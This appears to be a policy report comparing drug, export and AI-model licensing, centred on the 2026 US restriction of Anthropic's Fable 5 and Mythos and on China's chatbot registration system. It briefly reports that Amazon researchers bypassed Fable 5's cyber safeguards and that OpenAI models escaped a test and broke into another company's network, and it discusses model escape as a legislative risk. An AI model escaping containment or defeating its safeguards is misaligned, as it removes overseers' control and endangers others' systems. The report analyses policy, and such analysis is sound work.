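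A larger follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), supported the original finding. It showed that deadlines changed the timing of the FDA's decisions. Under the six-month limit, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen from that peak by a factor of nearly 12. Drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak.

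Carpenter and colleagues then compared the safety records of 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs. If 5% of other drugs received such a warning, about 15% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 32.

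Researchers suspected that reviewers were rushing the last stage, when the FDA settles a drug's label and consults outside advisers. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an advisory committee. Even if the FDA was right to approve a drug, a rushed label could be dangerous because it might recommend too high a dose or omit a harmful interaction.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the new results too. They reported clear errors in the data and said the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. Once they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also taken part in the 2008 argument.

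Formal deadlines are probably only one cause of hurried decisions. Cohen and colleagues found that 18.6% of drug approvals across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for other months. These regulators work to different deadlines, so the deadlines cannot explain a shared December peak. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed review causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not count the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

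A longer review does not necessarily make a drug safer. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) examined 260 drugs that the FDA approved from late 2013 to 2019. Drugs that took more than 400 days to review tended to face a safety withdrawal, new warning or alert sooner than the others, most likely because reviewers spend longer on drugs that already worry them.

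Doernberg and colleagues mainly tested another reform, Congress's 2007 expansion of the FDA's powers to monitor drugs after approval. Among 560 drugs, they found no statistically significant change in the time to the FDA's first safety action. But when the FDA did act within five years of approval, the median delay fell from 3.1 years to 1.8. Better monitoring may therefore reduce the harm from a hurried approval, but the evidence is too weak for Congress to rely on monitoring as a substitute for careful review.

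In 2008 the FDA became less strict about meeting its review deadlines, and since 2012 the clock for a wholly new drug has started only after the 60-day check that the application is complete. This seems a sensible compromise. The 1992 programme made approval much faster, and if it also made some drugs less safe, a little extra time at the end of a difficult review should prevent some of the harm.

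### Exports without a separate licence

In export control, the main reform has been to require fewer applications. A licence exception lets a company ship without applying if it meets published conditions. One exception covers many sensitive goods going to about three dozen friendly countries. To use it, the exporter must tell the buyer how the US government classifies the goods and get the buyer's written promise to follow the export rules.

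A license exception is as fast and consistent as a fixed rule, but the exporter judges whether it qualifies. If the exporter makes a mistake or lies, BIS may find out only after the goods have shipped. There is little public evidence on how often goods exported this way reach the wrong user.

Under the validated end-user programme, which BIS created in 2007, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments examines a foreign company's plant once. If the committee approves the plant, suppliers can send it a listed set of goods without applying for a licence each time. BIS publishes the names of the plants and the goods each may receive. The company must keep records and allow American officials to visit, though the GAO warned in 2008 that China had not yet agreed to a procedure for these visits.

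This arrangement keeps the expert judgement that a fixed rule lacks, but officials assess each plant only once. A chip factory that constantly needs spare parts and new machines can therefore avoid hundreds of separate waits. But a mistake by the committee is more serious, because it can affect every later shipment.

In August 2025, BIS announced that it would remove three chip plants in China from the Validated End-User (VEU) programme at the end of the year. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China* reports that all three belonged to South Korean companies. Samsung owned one and SK Hynix owned two, including a plant in Dalian that it had bought from Intel.

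The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) gives no reason for removing the authorizations except that the committee had decided to do so. BIS took no public comment on the rule. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Revoke VEU Status for China Facilities* (2025) reports that BIS elsewhere called the programme a "loophole" because it let certain foreign firms send chip-making equipment to China without a specific licence. The programme was designed to allow this, so the explanation does not show whether any of the three plants had broken a condition or become riskier.

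BIS's better argument for reviewing the programme was that a general permission for foreign-owned plants could undermine its controls on chip-making equipment, which it had greatly tightened since 2022. BIS said it intended to license what the plants needed for their existing work, but not to let them expand or upgrade their technology. It could have written those limits into the general permission instead.

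BIS expected the removal to produce 1,000 extra licence applications a year, about 3% of its total caseload. It estimated that completing the forms would take 495 hours in total, or about half an hour each. That estimate excludes waiting time, which is the main burden for exporters. If each application took the 2025 average of 62 days, the combined wait would be 62,000 days.

The government avoided much of that disruption, at least at first. Reuters reported that the government had granted Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences for 2026 shortly before the removal took effect. The companies could keep their plants running, but they now depend on a new decision every year, which would give officials a regular opportunity to ask for concessions.

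### The best available remedy for each failure

Some reforms address more than one failure. Openness, for example, may reduce political favouritism as well as secrecy, as the tariff exemptions suggested. In the table, "none" means that no remedy from the three licensing systems has good evidence behind it.

| Failure | Reform with the best evidence | What improved | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
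| Delay | Auctions for spectrum; more reviewers and time goals for drugs | Awards took 233 days instead of 720; average drug reviews fell from 33 months to 19 | Bidders may default; hurried approvals may be less safe |
| Secrecy | Regular publication, as with British export statistics and FDA refusal letters | Outsiders can see refusals | Rivals may learn from the information; no proof yet of better decisions |
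| Inconsistency | Auctions, for scarce rights only | The highest qualified bid wins | None for safety decisions; nobody has tested regular blind second reviews at the three agencies |
| Influence | Public files and outside oversight, as with the steel and aluminium tariff exemptions | No link between approvals and donations or lobbying | The evidence comes from tariffs, and the two programmes differed in other ways |
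| Leverage | None | Renewal rules protect broadcasters from losing a licence | Officials can still apply pressure through mergers and investigations |

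## What happened when governments began to clear AI models for release?

In June 2026 the US government forced an AI company to withdraw two of its models. This was the first time it had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model. It used an is-informed letter, one of the least open tools in export control. China has reviewed public chatbots and similar services since 2023. It calls this process "registration", although companies have to wait for an answer before they launch.

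### An order that disclaims licensing

The American dispute grew out of Mythos, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026 to a small group of companies. Mythos was unusually good at finding unknown flaws in software, and Anthropic considered it too dangerous to release to the general public. Twelve American partners received it first, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. About 40 more American software companies followed. Anthropic later sent the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them abroad, which the government approved, according to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*.

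On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints in full. It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The test must include a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners.

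The order does not provide for a verdict. It does not specify what happens if officials dislike what they find during the 30 days, and developers get no certificate or letter showing that the government was satisfied.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that part authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new AI models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this language. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, secured the voluntary framework and the 30-day limit. A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* states that earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

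The disclaimer in section 3(c) prevents officials from using the order as legal authority for a licensing system, but not from using another law. A later section preserves every power that agencies already had, and another states that nobody can enforce the order in court. A company that read section 3(c) as a promise not to require licences would therefore have been wrong, as Anthropic discovered ten days later.

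The order had other weaknesses. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding ordinary rule-making. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that a voluntary system would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, and noted that the order provided no new money.

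### The shutdown of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos technology for general use, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of those safeguards and told the company. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on an unrelated call with White House officials. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

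Officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, citing a national security threat but giving no details. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

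The letter did not mention American users, but they lost access too. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and many of its own engineers were foreign. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic had taken part in roughly the kind of review that the executive order describes. In the weeks before the launch, it had worked with the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute to test the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company says the government explicitly approved the release, but a source close to the company told Axios only that Anthropic had notified officials several times and that they had not objected. A written decision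 like an FDA approval letter would have settled whether officials had approved the release. Without one, Anthropic could not show what they had agreed to, and the earlier testing did not protect it once they became alarmed.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

Defending the controls, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, and that officials asked the company to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to do either. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them once Anthropic had fixed the problem. Lutnick also defended the controls, writing that there was an unacceptable risk of military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries obtaining the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk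 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Officials also defended singling out one company. One official told Axios that other models did not threaten national security in the same way because none was as capable as Mythos. Another complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that Anthropic had released the model despite knowing that somebody might defeat the safeguards.

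Trust had already weakened. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan summarise, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA had been urging emergency export controls before Fable's launch.

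Anthropic had the most to lose. It had filed to sell shares to the public, and its newest product had become unavailable after three days. In reply, it argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that were already known, and that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It added that no developer can yet make safeguards that cannot be bypassed, so the same standard would block almost every new frontier model.

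More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to Amazon's report, though Anthropic had shown her the report.

Both sides may have been right about the facts they emphasised. Anthropic compared the results of one test with what other models could already do. The government worried about what a skilled attacker might eventually get from a much stronger model once its safeguards had failed. A bypass that works for a few narrow requests adds little danger, but one that unlocks all of a model's hacking ability would in effect give the public the version that Anthropic had held back. Anthropic said no tester had found a bypass of that broader kind, and officials did not publish evidence that anyone had.

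The government therefore had a serious reason to act quickly, and Anthropic's own warnings about Mythos support that conclusion. It had much less reason to withhold the evidence from Anthropic, because it was asking the company to fix the problem. Anthropic said it had received only a verbal description of the problem.

### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The first is a section of the 2018 export control law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China and Russia.

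Neither ground fits the letter well. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter also covered civilians in other countries, such as Norway. The law on emerging technologies sets out a process that involves other departments and public notice. Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether the Commerce Department had followed that process, in a letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026).

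The harder legal question is whether a customer who uses a model over the internet receives an export. Suppose an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable 5. Anthropic's computers run the model and send back a few paragraphs. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, stay on those computers. If Anthropic had sent the engineer a copy of the weights, that would be much easier to call an export.

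BIS had long treated remote use as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that are still on the bureau's website and that the cloud-computing industry relies on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that merely having potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. The export rules on foreigners inside the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. BIS does not treat handing over object code as a release of the underlying technology, even though the recipient can sometimes use it to work out how the program was written.

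The government could give two answers. The first is that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But reconstructing a program from object code is a similar process, and BIS decided not to control that.

The second answer is that some replies might count as technology, which export law defines to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggested that a reply helping someone to build a cyberweapon might meet that definition, and called the government's authority plausible. Rozenshtein was writing before the letter became public. The letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular replies or the controlled items they might help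 to build.

The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, presumably because members thought that BIS lacked this power. Congress sometimes passes a law only to remove doubt, so the bill does not prove that BIS lacked it, but together with the bureau's own opinions it makes the government's position difficult. BIS's authority looks reasonably strong over model weights and weak over ordinary customers who never receive them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

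No court has decided whether the directive went beyond the 2018 law. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the directive did exceed the law, one of the few grounds for challenge the law still allows. It dropped the case after access returned.

### Access for listed partners, then for everyone

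Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides negotiated in private. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5, but not Fable 5, to the organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Axios found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concern.

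Four days later Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had committed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

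The controls lasted 18 days, much less than the 62 days BIS took on average to process an export application in 2025. But an exporter usually waits before it makes a sale, while Anthropic's customers lost a service they were already using. The commitment on future models matters more than the delay, because it gave officials a say over products that did not exist yet in exchange for lifting a restriction that a court might have found unlawful.

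OpenAI had meanwhile accepted limits without a public order. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. It called this a short-term step towards a wider release and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the process was not the best one. The government later cleared the model for general release.

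Anthropic and OpenAI ended up with similar restrictions on the same day. Anthropic received a legal order that it could in principle have challenged, while OpenAI received a request, so it had nothing to appeal.

### Who checked the decision?

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and did not need to. Those departments review sensitive export applications, but he said "is-informed" letters follow a different process (S&P Global, 2026).

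Kessler would not confirm that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. When members asked whether BIS had done that evaluation, he said the work belonged to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a separate part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models.

BIS was probably not the right body to test a frontier model, so relying on specialists was sensible. But Kessler did not say in his answers to the members what the specialists had concluded, or whether they had recommended a worldwide ban. If Anthropic's account is right, the government had tested the model and approved its release only days earlier. Different officials may have reached different conclusions, and an is-informed letter does not require a committee to settle such disagreements.

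Members of Congress asked many of the right questions. The four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, including whether other public models had the same capability and whether officials had tested them against the same standard. On 3 August, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six senior officials in a letter that Senator Schiff's office (2026) published. They asked what the standards are for restricting a model, which laws officials would rely on, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. They also asked how officials record changes that they informally ask a developer to make.

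The senators accepted that the government might have been responding to a real danger. They mentioned a July incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into another company's network. But they worried most that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they said one Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the shutdown. One share price is weak support, but a foreign hospital or bank would have an obvious reason to keep a second supplier after losing a model overnight.

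### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but declined to publish the document. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day officials discussed the framework at the White House with a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies there agreed to it.

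Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework covers closed models, which developers offer as a service without releasing the weights. A covered model must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials had not clearly defined either term. Companies should submit a nearly finished model, which the government will hold in a secure environment. While it is there, the developer's own employees may have only limited access to it. A group of officials, rather than a single agency, will run the review.

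That last condition could put a company at a disadvantage, because AI companies use their newest models for their own research and programming. A company that submitted its model might lose a month of use while a rival that had not submitted one kept using its own.

The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the policy. The exemption spares smaller developers a review that they could struggle to afford, and their models are less capable than the best closed ones. However, the usual argument for checking a model before release applies more strongly to open-weight models, because nobody can recall them, whereas Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours.

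A White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government does not have to broadcast everything that is unclassified. The case for hiding the test itself is stronger, because a published threshold might reveal what American agencies know about cyberattacks. The executive order classifies the test for that reason, but not the framework. Officials could publish the procedure, the deadlines and the right to challenge a decision without revealing the threshold.

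Secrecy also favours the companies that have read the document. Smaller and open-source developers were largely absent from the discussions, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it has not done so. On 13 October, Conner (2026) listed basic points that remained unclear in *The Many Open Questions*, including which models the framework covers.

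### Is this "de facto licensing"?

A person familiar with the events told Axios in June that the letter to Anthropic had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used almost the same phrase about the framework in August. The administration replies that developers choose whether to take part and that the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

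The critics were right about Anthropic's case between 12 and 30 June, because the company could not legally serve foreign users without a licence. OpenAI's case was less clear. It could have refused the government's request, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor, and an official had told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration.

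Kessler removed some of the doubt in July, when Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could get the next developer to come forward if the system was voluntary. Kessler answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they do not follow the executive order. A developer that skips the review therefore breaks no rule but risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The FCC used a similar method when its chairman told companies which policies to drop before it approved their mergers.

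This arrangement is weaker than a formal licence in one way, because the government must take the first step and may choose not to. But it can be worse for the developer, because a licensing law would normally set out what to submit, how long officials may take and where to appeal. A developer in the voluntary system knows only that officials can act against it later, even if they raised no objection before the launch.

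### China's registration system

China's government began reviewing generative AI services in 2023, before most other governments had decided whether to regulate them. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, but exempt research and internal use. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators have interpreted this broadly enough to cover ordinary chatbots.

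The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship. An application usually goes through four steps:

1. The company tests its own model against a national standard and writes a report.
2. It submits the report to the CAC's provincial office, together with details of its training data, a list of blocked keywords, its test questions and an account that officials can use to try the model.
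3. The provincial office examines the application and questions the model itself.
4. The central CAC reviews the case and, if satisfied, issues a registration number, which the company must display.

The Chinese term means filing or registration, but a company cannot launch its service until it has the number, so the system works more like a licence than a duty to inform the government. Companies that build an application on someone else's registered model can use a shorter local procedure.

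China has published its tests in unusual detail. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The table gives the main numerical tests.

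| What the company tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

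The last test stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Its questions must cover subjects such as China's history, culture and political system, so the model has to discuss them without giving an unacceptable answer. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept the same general approach.

These tests measure what a model tells its users much more than what it could help them do. The American classified test, by contrast, concerns cyberattacks. A Chinese model could pass every test in the table and still be very good at hacking.

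The CAC approved the first group of services, including Baidu's Ernie Bot, about two weeks after the rules took effect. It had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. It publishes each service's name, company, province and registration date, but not which applications failed or why.

Press reports fill a small part of this gap. In July 2024 the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou whose model had failed its first review. The employee said the reasons were unclear, so the company had to guess what to change, and the process took months. In June 2025 the same newspaper reported that the CAC had stalled an application by Apple and Alibaba to offer Apple's AI features in China. It linked the delay to the trade dispute with the United States. If the link is correct, Beijing has used a pending AI application as a bargaining tool,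 much as Washington has used chip licences.

### How the two systems measure up

The table lists the information that outsiders would need to judge the two systems properly.

| Measure | Unknown in the United States | Unknown in China |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How many models officials have reviewed, and how many they delayed or asked developers to change | Number of applications, refusals and withdrawals |
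| Visibility | The framework, the threshold and the test results | Reasons for decisions, and the dates of applications |
| Influence | What companies told officials in private, and whether it changed a decision | Contacts between applicants, the CAC and political leaders |
| Consistency | How comparable models scored on the same test | Whether provincial offices and individual reviewers agree |

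The public record is too incomplete to calculate a meaningful approval rate for either country. Officials are known to have held back two American models, and both were eventually released to the public, but two cases are too few to give a rate, and developers may have changed or postponed other models without telling anyone. In China, outsiders know only the number of successes. If the 700 registrations came from 800 applicants, the CAC approved 88% of them, but if they came from 2,000, it approved 35%. Many companies also revise their models and reapply, so the first-round approval rate is probably lower than the eventual one, as it is for American drugs.

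China is more open than the United States about its rules, although its government usually reveals little about censorship. A Chinese developer can read the standard and test its model before applying, which an American developer that was not invited to the White House cannot do. The United States is more open about disputes. Anthropic could publish its objections, journalists obtained the letters, and members of Congress questioned Kessler in public. But this openness depended on leaks and on a company willing to complain. If Lutnick had sent the same letter to a small developer that stayed quiet, outsiders might never have learned of it.

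The evidence on who influenced the American case is mixed. Amazon's call set off the events, but Amazon is unlikely to have meant to harm Anthropic, in which it holds a large stake, and nobody has shown that it asked for export controls. There is stronger reason to suspect political hostility. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military uses of its models. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the label was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. A divided appeals court in Washington has separately allowed the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic's models, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

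Those cases involve a different department and decision, so they do not prove that Lutnick acted from the same motive. The administration also lifted the controls in under three weeks in return for security commitments, with no known payment or political favour. That fits genuine alarm better than a plan to ruin the company. In China, political influence is part of the system's stated purpose, because a service must meet the government's political standards before the public can use it.

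China's published thresholds should make its decisions more consistent, at least for models that pass or fail clearly. Close cases depend partly on luck. If 91% of a model's answers are acceptable overall, a random sample of 1,000 will fall below the 90% limit about one time in eight. Differences between graders could matter more, and the CAC publishes nothing about them.

In the United States, officials took no action on GPT-5.5, stopped Fable 5 by order and limited GPT-5.6 by request. These decisions could be consistent if Fable 5 was far more dangerous than GPT-5.5 and OpenAI cooperated before it launched GPT-5.6. They could also reflect the administration's poor relations with Anthropic. The government could let cleared members of Congress see how the three models performed on the same classified test, which would show whether the difference in treatment matched a difference in risk.

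## What would the current proposals for licensing AI require?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a developer to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would require it, and others that would let the government stop a dangerous model, but none has become law. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by the Democrats, who won the November midterm elections.

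According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three of the bills share a basic design. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, wrote the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban the most powerful systems.

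### Permission or a power to stop

The bills differ most in what happens while officials are still deciding. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and the government reaches no decision until June. If the developer needs a licence, its customers must wait until June, which harms the developer. If the government only has a power to halt models, the developer can release the model on 1 March, and it may harm the public before officials decide.

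MONITOR would create a true licence, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe it as formalising the Trump administration's current approach.

The Sanders and Casar bill combines a ban with permits. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, the bill would prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

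Work on other advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and a review process, and developers would then need permits. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's head would decide what counts as "advanced" AI and could change the threshold as the technology improved. Developers would have to give the department full access to their data centres and computer systems.

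These definitions give officials wide discretion. The ban depends on what counts as a broad range of tasks, and on whether officials compare the system with an average person or an expert. On a strict reading, it might cover models already on sale. The permit system has the same weakness as BIS's is-informed letters, because the official who grants permission also decides who needs it.

SAFE falls between a licence and a power to halt. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. If developers had to wait for the evaluators to finish, the test would work much like a licence even without formal approval. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a similar requirement in 2025. According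 to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers above a set level of computing power would have had to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before release.

The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides, and who must show what | Time limits and other main terms | Status in December 2026 |
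|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building and deploying superintelligence; work on "advanced" AI | A new department; developers need its permission | Pause until rules are ready; up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in the House (H.R. 10538) |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Commerce Department; developers need its approval | Outside organisations do the testing | Introduced in the Senate |
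| SAFE AI Act | Internal use, release and the pace of development | Commerce Department; models must meet its standards | Most duties begin after 18 months | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training, internal use and release that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, who must support an order with evidence | Orders last 45 or 90 days; hearing, then court; final orders published; developers pay fees and hire verifiers | In House committees (H.R. 9925); Trahan has published a revision |
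| AI Kill Switch Act | The most powerful AI systems | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems | A continuing technical duty | Introduced in the House |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Major risks that developers know about | Commerce Secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions | Power to block unsafe models; would override state laws | Talks stalled in September |
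| Anthropic's draft | Models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk | A court; the government must prove the danger | Evaluators need no licence; would override some state laws | Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of it |
| Dario Amodei's plan | Risky training, and use of a much stronger model to build the next | Government could block training; developers must assess risks and accept outside tests | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days | Outline for legislation |

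### How an emergency order would work

A power to halt a model can be as vague as a power to license one, unless the law specifies what officials must prove and how quickly. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out a detailed procedure under which the Commerce Secretary could act against an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that a model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The disaster must also involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control.

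The procedure has five steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary finding and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hand over the information behind the order, show that "adequate evidence" supports it, and decide within 30 days of the request.
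3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions, the Secretary must issue a final order with written facts and reasons.
4. The final order lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding based on the facts at that time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then appeal.

The order must also state the conditions for ending it. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets them, and must answer a request to lift it within 14 days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

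This procedure would have given Anthropic a written basis for the order and, if the company had asked for a hearing, the evidence, which is much more than it got in June. Congress would have received a copy within three days.

However, the court protection would not have helped, because courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until the Secretary had issued a final one. The restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so they could have begun and ended before any other challenge was possible. The Secretary would not have had to publish the provisional order, although a written decision to lift it would have become public, possibly with redactions.

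The July version would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction that bypassed it. BIS could therefore no longer use an is-informed letter for that purpose. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick justified the June letter by the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models. A future Secretary could cite the same risk and argue that the restriction was an ordinary export decision, outside the procedure.

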